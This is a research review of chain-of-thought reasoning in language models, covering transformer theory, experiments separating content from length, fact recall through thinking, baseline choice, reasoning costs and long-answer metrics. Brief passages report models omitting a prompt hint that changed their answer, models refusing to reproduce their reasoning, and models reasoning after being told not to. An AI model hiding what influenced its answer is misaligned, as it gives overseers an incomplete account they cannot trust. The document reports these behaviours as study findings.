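Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer combines what the model has computed about a token with what it has computed about earlier ones, then passes the result to the next layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it writes a token. The smaller Qwen model in Kurtulush's tests uses the same 28 layers for easy and hard questions. Once the model has written a token, that token goes back in at the first layer, and the computation can continue from there.

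Suppose five cups hold A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a question lists a series of swaps. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 2 gives B, A, C, D, E. Swapping cups 2 and 3 then gives B, C, A, D, E, and swapping cups 1 and 3 gives A, C, B, D, E. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, so the hundredth swap is no harder than the first. A model that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. The puzzle of whether a coin is still heads up is easier, because the order of the flips doesn't matter and the model only has to count them.

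Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on both kinds of problem. A single layer can be enough for the coin puzzle. Transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed on repeated squaring, evaluating logic circuits, and problems like the one with the cups. With a chain of thought, a few layers were enough.

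Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much written steps can add in principle. Let n be the length of the question and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before answering. TIME(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens first. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right, they showed that

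TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left half holds because a transformer can imitate one step of the machine with each token it writes, and the tokens record what the machine has stored so far. The right half means that when the chain of thought is about as long as the question, the transformer can't solve anything that would take a computer much more than n² steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) still starts from the same two bounds.

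The benefit therefore depends on how many tokens the model writes. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length (roughly ten tokens for a 1,000-token question), the transformer gains little. If it writes about as many tokens as the question has, it can track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups with their 120 possible arrangements. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, transformers can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems, which include most of those that ordinary computers handle well. Li and colleagues proved a related result for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real models do. With T written tokens, such a transformer can evaluate any logic circuit of T gates, in effect by writing the output of one gate at a time.

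These theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it or that a prompt will get it to write the right steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, a small change to the usual architecture, and precision that increases slowly with the length of the text. The version in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) fixes the number of written tokens in advance, whereas a real model has to determine when to stop.

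In Merrill and Sabharwal's setting, the claim that a transformer can't follow the cups without writing anything down rests on an unproved conjecture that most specialists accept. The claim also concerns lists of swaps that can grow without limit. A network could handle a hundred swaps in seven rounds of computation by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Kurtulush calculated that a related theorem by Chen and colleagues would guarantee failure for the 28-layer Qwen model only for prompts with a number of tokens written as a 1 followed by more than 10^34 zeros.

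The theory explains how written steps could help, but only experiments can show whether a model needs them for a school word problem. The best evidence is Kurtulush's finding that direct answers got worse as problems needed more calculations, while answers with a chain of thought barely got worse. Kurtulush also cites an older experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write the steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

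### Planning a solution and carrying it out

A model might fail a word problem because it sets up the wrong calculation or because it makes mistakes carrying it out. Sprague and colleagues separated these two causes by having models write a formal plan. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is a short Python program that divides 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

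They compared five conditions on GSM8K, on a version of it with larger numbers, and on two sets of logic problems, ContextHub and FOLIO. For the logic problems, the plan was a list of statements in formal logic.

| Condition | What the model writes | What works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer | The model, at once |
| Chain of thought | Steps in ordinary language, then the answer | The model, step by step |
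| Plan and direct solution | A formal plan, then the answer | The model, at once |
| Plan and step-by-step solution | A formal plan, steps, then the answer | The model, step by step |
| Plan and external solver | A formal plan | A Python interpreter or a theorem prover |

For many models and datasets, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement over direct answers. The models did well only when they also worked through the steps, with or without a formal plan, and this mattered most in mathematics. The external solver did best in most cases, even though it was at a slight disadvantage because plans it couldn't parse counted as wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, as random guesses.

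In the external-solver condition, the model writes only the plan, so a high score means most of its plans were right. The same models did much worse when they had to answer directly from such a plan. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a solver, because it helps the model keep track of its working and can do so on problems that no solver accepts.

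This conclusion probably holds only for models that already understand the question. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA 137B reached a wrong answer. In 46%, the reasoning was almost right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step, but the other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. The five-way comparison also uses only problems that someone can write as a program or in formal logic. No interpreter can turn an outline about jellyfish into a good paragraph, so planning might matter more for that kind of writing.

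### Content or length

A chain of thought stores intermediate results and gives the model more tokens to compute with. Kurtulush acknowledges that comparing long replies with short ones can't separate these effects. Wei and colleagues had tried to separate them in 2022 by changing what LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B wrote for each GSM8K problem.

Writing only an equation before the answer improved the models' results little on GSM8K, although it helped on problems with one or two steps. Wei and colleagues thought the GSM8K questions were too hard to turn into an equation without first reasoning in words. In another version, the models wrote a row of dots, one for each character of the equation. This did about as well as answering directly, so extra tokens alone did not help these models.

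They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was again about the same as for direct answers. If the exemplars helped only by making relevant knowledge easier to access, they should have helped in this order too. The result suggests that when the reasoning came first, the models were using the steps they had written.

The test with dots is not conclusive, because nobody had trained these models to use dots. Jin and colleagues later reported that longer steps in the exemplars raised accuracy, and that even incorrect reasoning could help if it was long enough. However, longer exemplars may change what a model writes as well as how much it writes.

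Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, avoided that problem by comparing a model's attempts with one another. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times. They paired each short attempt with one that was at least 50% longer but followed the same plan, and used another language model to check that the plans matched. On competition mathematics problems, the longer attempts of 13 reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate, practically no difference. For a family of models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, the longer attempts were 1.9 points more accurate. On GSM8K, length also helped some models that weren't using built-in reasoning, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points.

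If the attempts had not been matched by plan, long ones would have looked harmful, because models write more when they are struggling. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern on trivia questions. On average, gpt-oss-20b used 41 thinking tokens on questions whose answers it recalled and 174 on those it didn't.

Wang and Reid then compared the extra text in pairs where the longer attempt was right and the shorter one wrong with that in the opposite pairs. Checking a result was more common in the first group, but restating and elaborating were not. In a separate test with six models, they padded short chains of thought with fluent text that contained no reasoning, which changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Chains of roughly the same length that spelled out the reasoning beat the padded ones by 2 to 25 points. Every chain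 in these tests already contained a solution, so the tests show that more words alone add little to a solution, but they don't measure how much of the original advantage over a direct answer comes from extra computation.

Another way to test content is to give one model a chain of thought that a different model wrote. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) did this with two versions of Olmo-3 7B, an open model. The early version had learned only from example replies, while the final one had also gone through reinforcement learning. Each version wrote out its working for 100 additions of two- or four-digit numbers, then gave a final answer after reading its own working or the other version's.

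When given working written by the early version of the model, the early version got 89% of the sums right and the final version got 91%. When given working written by the final version, they got 96% and 95%. Accuracy depended more on which version wrote the working than on which version used it. But the differences amount to only a few sums, and Dalton didn't hold length constant. The sums were also so easy that the early and final versions got 99% and 98% right with no working. Finished working often includes the total, so the model may only have had to copy it.

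### Retrieving facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking also helps with questions such as who the 10th king of Nepal was. None of the explanations above accounts for this, because the model either learned the name in training or didn't, and there is nothing to calculate.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with a thinking mode on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, all closed-book. They collected up to 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. The advantage from thinking often grew as k increased, whereas it should have shrunk if thinking only made the model's most likely answers more consistent. With enough attempts, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified.

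About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact. Thinking didn't help more on questions that needed several steps or some reasoning, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. The table gives the model's accuracy on a single attempt. The last two rows come from a separate calculation, so they may not be exactly comparable with the first two.

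| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think", repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Own reasoning, only attempts that state facts and get them all right | 31.3 | 59.8 |

On these figures, meaningless text gives about three quarters of the benefit of real thinking on the first set of questions and almost nine tenths on the second. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model must gain something from the length itself. But on SimpleQA-Verified, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

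The models here differ from those in the test with dots, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Reasoning models spend much of their training producing text before an answer, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that they learn to use those tokens for computation that the words don't show. Wang and Reid's test also added padding to existing reasoning, whereas here the filler replaced the reasoning.

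Gekhman and colleagues still attribute most of the benefit to the content of the reasoning, because filler of any length did worse than real thinking when they scored the model over many attempts (pass@k). The reasoning for these questions mostly lists candidate answers, describes searches the model can't run, and mentions related facts. It seldom contains a derivation. The researchers extracted the facts, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while filler of the same length did much worse. When they replaced the reasoning with the list of facts and left thinking on, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full reasoning, using far less text.

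The question about Nepal is one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples. The model named the wrong man with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when it was given only the facts about the earlier kings. The researchers compare this to how thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for a person to remember. However, their filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so some lists may have included the right name as a candidate. In those cases, the model may have been choosing from a list more than remembering.

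False facts in the reasoning seem to make the final answer worse. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers. A gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question, but this is still a correlation. An attempt that starts badly may produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

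*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), partly by the same researchers, found that thinking helps most with facts that are hard to retrieve. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. The strongest models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only with thinking.

These gains are larger than the few points that chain-of-thought prompting added on knowledge questions in Sprague and colleagues' experiments, probably because many of those questions were multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the answer, and because most of the models had no training in long reasoning. For models with such training, the earlier prediction that thinking would only slightly improve the factual accuracy of a long answer may be too low, at least when the facts are obscure.

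### Whether the written steps cause the answer

A chain of thought can seem to cause an answer when it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after thinking. Its reasoning did little more than repeat the question and plan a search. The model also answered 2018 with filler of the same length in place of the reasoning, so the content of the reasoning probably didn't make the difference.

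In other cases the written steps clearly affect the answer. Dalton picked ten sums that both versions of Olmo-3 could do without any working, but for which the early version had written incorrect working. Given this working, the early version gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The final version did so seven times and gave the right answer the other three. Dalton also interrupted the working two thirds of the way through and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell to around 20%, on sums that the models got almost entirely right with no working.

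The answer may still not depend on any particular sentence. Dalton had the models continue partly written solutions while blocking their attention to chosen parts. Hiding the step that used a carried digit changed the result only slightly more often than hiding a random step. For the final version, hiding both that step and the one that produced the carry did more damage than hiding a random pair, presumably because the model could work out the carry again from nearby text unless both steps were hidden.

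A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. Dalton cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that reasoning models may change their answer because of a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint. Written steps are often a cause of the answer, but they are not a complete record of how the model reached it.

### What a long answer could use

A long answer provides some of these benefits without any thinking beforehand. By the last sentence of a paragraph about jellyfish, a model has already written a hundred tokens or more. It can use them as it would a chain of thought, to build on earlier steps and recall related facts. A sentence about nerve cells may make the ring of nerves easier to recall, much as naming the earlier kings of Nepal made it easier to recall the tenth. A chain of thought therefore has less to add than in arithmetic, where a direct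 answer has nothing before it except the question.

The opening sentences of a long answer usually state the main claim, but the model writes them before any reasoning it could draw on. This is much like the test in which Wei and colleagues had models give their reasoning after the answer. Asked who ruled France in 1830, a model might begin with Charles X and add Louis-Philippe two sentences later. If it had first listed the French kings with their dates, it could have opened by saying that France had two kings that year.

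It also works better for a model to check its claims before the answer than inside it. In a hidden chain of thought, the model can make a wrong claim, test it and correct it, and the reader sees only the result. If the model did this in the answer, the mistake would stay in the text.

Recall is probably the mechanism that matters most for explanations, because they contain many facts and few calculations. It also has the clearest risk, since a false fact in the notes for a paragraph could make several sentences wrong, rather than the single name at stake in the Nepal example. The experiments with lists of facts suggest having the model write down a few relevant facts and check them before it starts the paragraph.

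## How much does the prompt add when models already reason unasked?

Telling a strong model to think step by step often adds only a few points to its accuracy on short questions, because the model tends to work through the problem anyway. The reasoning still matters, especially in mathematics, where accuracy drops sharply if an evaluator makes the model answer without writing any. Two experiments on the same model can therefore show very different gains, depending on whether the "direct answer" baseline lets the model reason first.

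### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy with a direct answer. If the direct answers also contain reasoning, the measured gain is too small, as in a drug trial where some of the control group took the drug.

Ariel and colleagues measured this error with 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) of up to 35 billion parameters. They turned off built-in thinking in models that had it. Each model answered the same questions under three conditions. The first used a step-by-step prompt, and the second asked for the answer alone (the requested baseline). In the third, the researchers opened an answer box in the model's reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens (the forced baseline). They repeated this with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, because small changes in layout can also affect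 accuracy.

In one example, a Qwen model had to say which number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. Asked for only the final answer, it first explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached the correct answer, 3/2, in 84 tokens. When the answer box was already opened for it, so that it had to answer before reasoning, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With the step-by-step prompt, it answered correctly in 218 tokens. On this question, chain-of-thought prompting was no more accurate than asking for only the final answer, although the model evidently needed to reason.

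Replies like the first one are common. On average, 43% of the requested answers on GSM8K ran past 16 tokens, the forced baseline's limit. The figure was also 43% on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some models almost never gave a long answer on GSM8K, and others always did.

A long reply doesn't always contain reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had another language model read 2,525 of the requested answers, and it found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Models therefore reasoned in roughly a quarter of all their requested answers on that test. They reasoned more often on harder questions, where reasoning can help more.

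Practically every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt didn't mention showing working, and a third were still long when the models were instructed not to show any "under any circumstances". Average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% regardless of the prompt's wording.

### Correcting the gain

The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, chain-of-thought prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one. When asked for the answer alone, the model still gave long answers to 79% of the problems. In a smaller sample that the judge read, all its long answers contained reasoning.

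A simple formula accounts for most of the gap between 2.7 and 16.0. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long answers are as accurate as those with a chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. The model's accuracy in the requested baseline is then

R = wC + (1 − w)F,

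and subtracting this from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

The prompt can help only on the questions that the model answers briefly without it. For Qwen4-Max, the share of these questions, 1 − w, is 0.21 and C − F is 16.0, so the formula predicts a gain of 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

The two assumptions are only roughly true. Across the 29 models, accuracy on the same MATH-500 questions was 17.7% for forced answers, 38.0% for long requested answers and 46.9% for answers with a chain of thought. The unrequested reasoning brought most, but not all, of the benefit of a chain of thought.

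The correction fails on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of its answers are long names, so a reply can pass 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the replies above that cutoff contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens missed 87% of the replies that contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also added only 0.7 points for the median model on this test, which left little to correct.

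### What happens to the older claims

The choice of baseline can change which of two models appears to benefit more. In a follow-up with larger models, Llama 3.1 70B gained 38.8 points on GSM8K over its requested answers, and Mistral Large 3 gained 40.4. Over forced answers, Llama gained 60.6 points and Mistral 40.6. When asked for the answer alone, Llama had written long answers to 41% of the questions and Mistral to almost none.

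The original 29 models form 406 pairs. Switching the baseline reversed the order of 20% of these pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. On BIG-Bench Hard, which had slightly fewer pairs, it reversed 18%. Changing only the prompt template reversed far fewer. The correction reduced the pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

Claims about which models benefit most are therefore the least certain. Kojima and colleagues reported that the gain grows with model size. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models that differ only in size. On MATH-500, the gain rose with size in seven series with the requested baseline, but in only four with the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose in six series with the requested baseline and in all eight with the forced one. Chain-of-thought prompting rarely hurt the smallest model in a series, although Wei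 and colleagues had found in 2022 that it hurt small models.

Claims about which kinds of question benefit from chain-of-thought prompting are better supported. On BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks over a baseline that requested direct answers, and 18.2 points more over one that forced them. This supports the main conclusion of Sprague and colleagues, whose direct-answer baseline left models little room to reason.

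Unprompted reasoning probably also had little effect on the gains that Wei and colleagues reported. Their direct-answer condition didn't prevent models from reasoning, but its prompt contained solved examples that gave only the answers. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before GSM8K questions, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Models from 2022 also had much less training in writing out solutions, so they were probably less likely to reason unasked.

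Forcing an answer by beginning the model's reply can change how the model answers, besides preventing it from reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B almost always kept its requested answers short, yet it got 36.2% of the MATH-500 problems right when asked for only the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply with an opened answer box. The better baseline depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for brief answers should compare against requested answers, while a researcher studying what written reasoning contributes needs a baseline closer to forced answers.

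### Switching thinking off

Comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off may not isolate the effect of reasoning. The switch controls only the separate block of reasoning before the reply, so a model with thinking off can still reason in the reply itself. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens in six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3.

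The study used two tests for each of three kinds of question: yes-or-no, multiple-choice, and what the paper calls open-ended. A language model judged whether the text around each answer contained an actual inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Its judgments matched those of human annotators 98.8% of the time on a sample of 600 replies. The table gives the share of replies with a visible inference, first with thinking off and then with an added instruction to answer without any reasoning. Thinking can't be turned off completely in Gemini 3 Flash, so "off" means the lowest setting for that model.

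| Kind of question | Thinking off (%) | Thinking off and told not to reason (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple-choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| "Open-ended" | 99.7 | 62.0 |

Turning thinking off is not the same as telling a model to hide its working, so the 99.7% figure does not necessarily show disobedience. In one example, a geometry problem, the basic prompt asks only for the final answer in a box, and showing the steps first is a reasonable reply. The 62.0% figure is more striking because the prompt in that case explicitly ruled out reasoning.

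In the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled, the stricter instruction raised the share of open-ended replies that contained only an answer from almost zero to about 40%, and also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. Accuracy changed much less on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. When Lei and colleagues wrote the start of the reply themselves, which they did with the Qwen and DeepSeek models, accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open-ended ones.

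"Open-ended" here means that the prompt offers no answer options. The answers in the two open-ended tests, GSM8K and MATH, are usually a number or a short expression, so the study provides no direct evidence about paragraph-length answers.

Because the open-ended questions were all mathematics, the comparison also mixes the effect of format with that of subject. Lei and colleagues partly separated the two by taking questions with numerical answers from two multiple-choice tests and giving them to Qwen3-32B in three formats. Visible inference appeared in 36.9% of replies to the yes-or-no versions, 87.0% for multiple choice and 90.1% when there were no options. Removing the options made little difference when the question required a calculation, so much of the gap between 45.6% and 99.7% in the table probably comes from the mathematics. The yes-or-no versions made direct answers easier, presumably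 because they supplied a proposed answer to check.

### Consistency, time and tokens

The prompt can make a model less consistent even when it raises average accuracy. In the Wharton business school report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt. They used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, part of the difficult GPQA science test.

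Among the five models without built-in reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting raised average scores most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7 points), compared with a prompt that asked for a direct answer. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues call these improvements modest, though 13.5 points is a sizeable gain on such hard questions. When they gave no instruction about how to answer, most models wrote some reasoning anyway.

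The repeated trials also measured consistency, which one attempt per question cannot do. Suppose a model answering directly gets one question right in all 25 trials and another in none. With a chain of thought, it gets the first right 24 times and the second 15 times. Its average accuracy rises from 50% to 78%, but it no longer answers any question correctly every time. With the step-by-step prompt, the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 points, while the share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by 10.1 points. Occasional errors on easy questions may matter more to some users than extra successes on hard ones.

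The three reasoning models gained much less. Telling them to think step by step raised average accuracy by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their replies also took 20% to 80% longer, which added about 10 to 20 seconds. Replies from models without built-in reasoning took 5 to 15 seconds longer and, in the extreme case, seven times as long as a direct answer.

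The report compares models from about the same period, although its title suggests a decline over time. Its conclusion about models without built-in reasoning is uncertain because it used requested baselines, so a small gain could mean either that reasoning helped little or that the model had already reasoned. For models with built-in reasoning, the result more clearly shows the effect of adding an instruction to reasoning that already takes place. Similarly, according to Ariel and colleagues, Preet and colleagues found in 2026 that prompting techniques added little, while turning on a model's built-in reasoning added between 2.1 and 12.7 points.

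Built-in reasoning adds expense as well as delay. OpenAI charges the same rate for hidden reasoning tokens as for visible text, and a reply may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens before writing a 200-token paragraph, the output costs 16 times as much as the paragraph alone. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes the same billing rule, which applies even when the company returns none of the thinking. A model can also reach its token limit while still reasoning, in which case the user pays but receives no answer. OpenAI suggests that developers initially leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output.

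### What developers now recommend

AI developers have largely stopped recommending the instruction to "think step by step". OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3, o4-mini and similar models, advises against chain-of-thought prompts because the models already reason internally. It adds that the instruction may not improve performance and can sometimes hinder it. OpenAI now files that guide among its older documentation. Its current guide advises users of GPT-5 models to give a clear goal, firm constraints and a specified output format, without prescribing every intermediate step. The prompting section of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers topics such as writing style and when the model should ask questions, but doesn't mention step-by-step prompts. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* also suggests starting with general instructions.

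OpenAI's guides include no test results for this advice, but it is consistent with the changes of about three points that Meincke and colleagues measured. The advice doesn't rule out more specific instructions. Telling a model to check each date against a source, for example, gives it information about the task that "think step by step" doesn't.

Asking for reasoning may backfire with some models. Anthropic warns that several of its recent models might refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. Asking them to show their working on a mathematics problem is presumably still acceptable, but the boundary between the two requests isn't obvious.

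Users who want more or less reasoning can usually change a setting instead of the prompt. Gemini 3 models reason at the "high" level by default, according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*. Developers are removing the lowest settings from their strongest models. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning effort set to "none", although the smaller GPT-6 Luna still accepts them. Users can't turn off reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but they can in Claude Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort levels. Google doesn't let users turn off thinking in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro, and its Gemini 4 models don't support the "minimal" level.

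### A direct answer as long as a paragraph

The baseline that forces the model to answer in a few words can't be used as it stands for paragraph-length answers. If the evaluator removes the limit, the model can reason as it explains.

Starting the answer for the model doesn't solve this. An opening such as "Jellyfish have no brain, but they do have" would prevent the model from planning first, but it would also supply the correction that a good answer has to make. A neutral opening such as "The answer is as follows" wouldn't supply the correction, but the model could still write a plan after it.

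The formula for short answers cannot provide the requested baseline either. Every paragraph is longer than 16 tokens, so w is 1 and the predicted gain is (1 − 1)(C − F) = 0 for any model and question. The gain is zero because the formula assumes that a long answer is already as good as one written after a chain of thought, which is the assumption an experiment on long answers needs to test.

The closest practical equivalent is to prevent the model from reasoning before the first sentence of its answer, without restricting what follows. An evaluator can turn thinking off, ask the model to begin with its answer, and check that it did, much as Sprague and colleagues recorded where each short answer began. If a model's thinking can't be turned off, the evaluator can only compare less thinking with more. If the answers are equally good, thinking may not have helped, or a little may have been enough.

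## How can one tell whether a long answer has improved?

Most evaluators judge a long answer by checking its factual claims one at a time, or by asking a person or a language model to compare it with another answer. Longer answers tend to have a lower share of correct claims, but language model judges often choose them over shorter ones. Chain-of-thought prompting could therefore seem to improve or worsen answers just because it changes their length.

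### Matching words

Two good paragraphs on the same topic will almost never match word for word, so early research on long answers measured how much wording an answer shared with a reference. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) surveys question-answering datasets and lists only versions of one such measure, ROUGE, for the ELI5 dataset.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

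Suppose the reference is "Jellyfish have no brain but they have nerves". The answer "Jellyfish have nerves but no brain" means the same thing, but the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both is "jellyfish have no brain", which is four words. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/8 and the score is 0.57. The false answer "Jellyfish have no nerves but they have brains" shares six of its eight words with the reference, in order, and scores 0.75.

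Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found similar failures on ELI5. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 out of 100 and giving the answer to a randomly chosen other question scored 16.2, while a system that retrieved documents and wrote an answer scored 16.1. Their own system scored 24.4, higher than the 21.2 for the longest human answer. But people preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time.

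ROUGE-L agrees least with human ratings when a question has many good answers. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of 2,079 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the answers exactly as people did, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.56 on factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, 0.11 on ASQA, and −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, which most resemble ELI5.

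### Recovering the short answers

ASQA allows a better test because each ambiguous question comes with a list of more precise questions and their short answers. For the question about France in 1830, these might ask who ruled before the July Revolution and who ruled after it. To compute Disambig-F1, Stelmakh and colleagues gave each long answer to a reading model, trained to find short answers in a text, and had it answer the precise questions. The score is

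Disambig-F1 = (1/N) Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i φ(ŷ_ki, y_ki),

where N is the number of ambiguous questions, n_k is the number of precise questions for question k, and φ is the word overlap between the short answer that the reading model found, ŷ_ki, and the correct one, y_ki. If a paragraph names only Charles X, the reading model can find one of the two answers, and the paragraph scores about 0.5.

Stelmakh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between Disambig-F1 and human assessments of what it measures. They calculated this from the average scores of just six sources of answers, some much better than others. Xian and colleagues compared scores for individual answers and found a correlation of only 0.23. Disambig-F1 therefore seems safer for ranking systems than for grading a single answer.

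Disambig-F1 also measures only recall, which favours long answers. Wikipedia passages averaging 197 words scored 25.8, while 63-word answers that a model wrote from such passages scored 21.2. People had a slightly better overall impression of the model's answers. Disambig-F1 can't be used on ELI5, which has no list of short answers to recover.

### Checking claims one at a time

Claim checking doesn't need a reference answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version for biographies. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. The checker retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a model whether the claim is true or false. The FActScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Scoring whole sentences would be cruder, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

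Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography and gave ChatGPT a score of 58%. The best automatic checker for each system came within two points of the human score, although it was less reliable on individual claims. The score excludes questions a model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

An isolated claim can be impossible to check. In "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the film is unidentified, and the actor's Wikipedia page may not name the director. SAFE, a method from 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, and runs several Google searches before giving a verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore and SAFE with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims. FActScore matched the majority on 70.0%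 of claims and SAFE on 84.5%, but SAFE took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer. The paper's own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. It matched the majority on 89.3% of claims, took about 7 minutes per answer and cost 7 cents.

Explanations also contain sentences that nobody could check, such as a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. FActScore and SAFE extract claims from these too. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed to extract only verifiable claims. It processes each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace words like "he" with a name. It then uses each claim as a Google query and gives up to ten results to a model, which labels the claim supported or unsupported. When annotators compared VERISCORE's claims with SAFE's, they preferred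 SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

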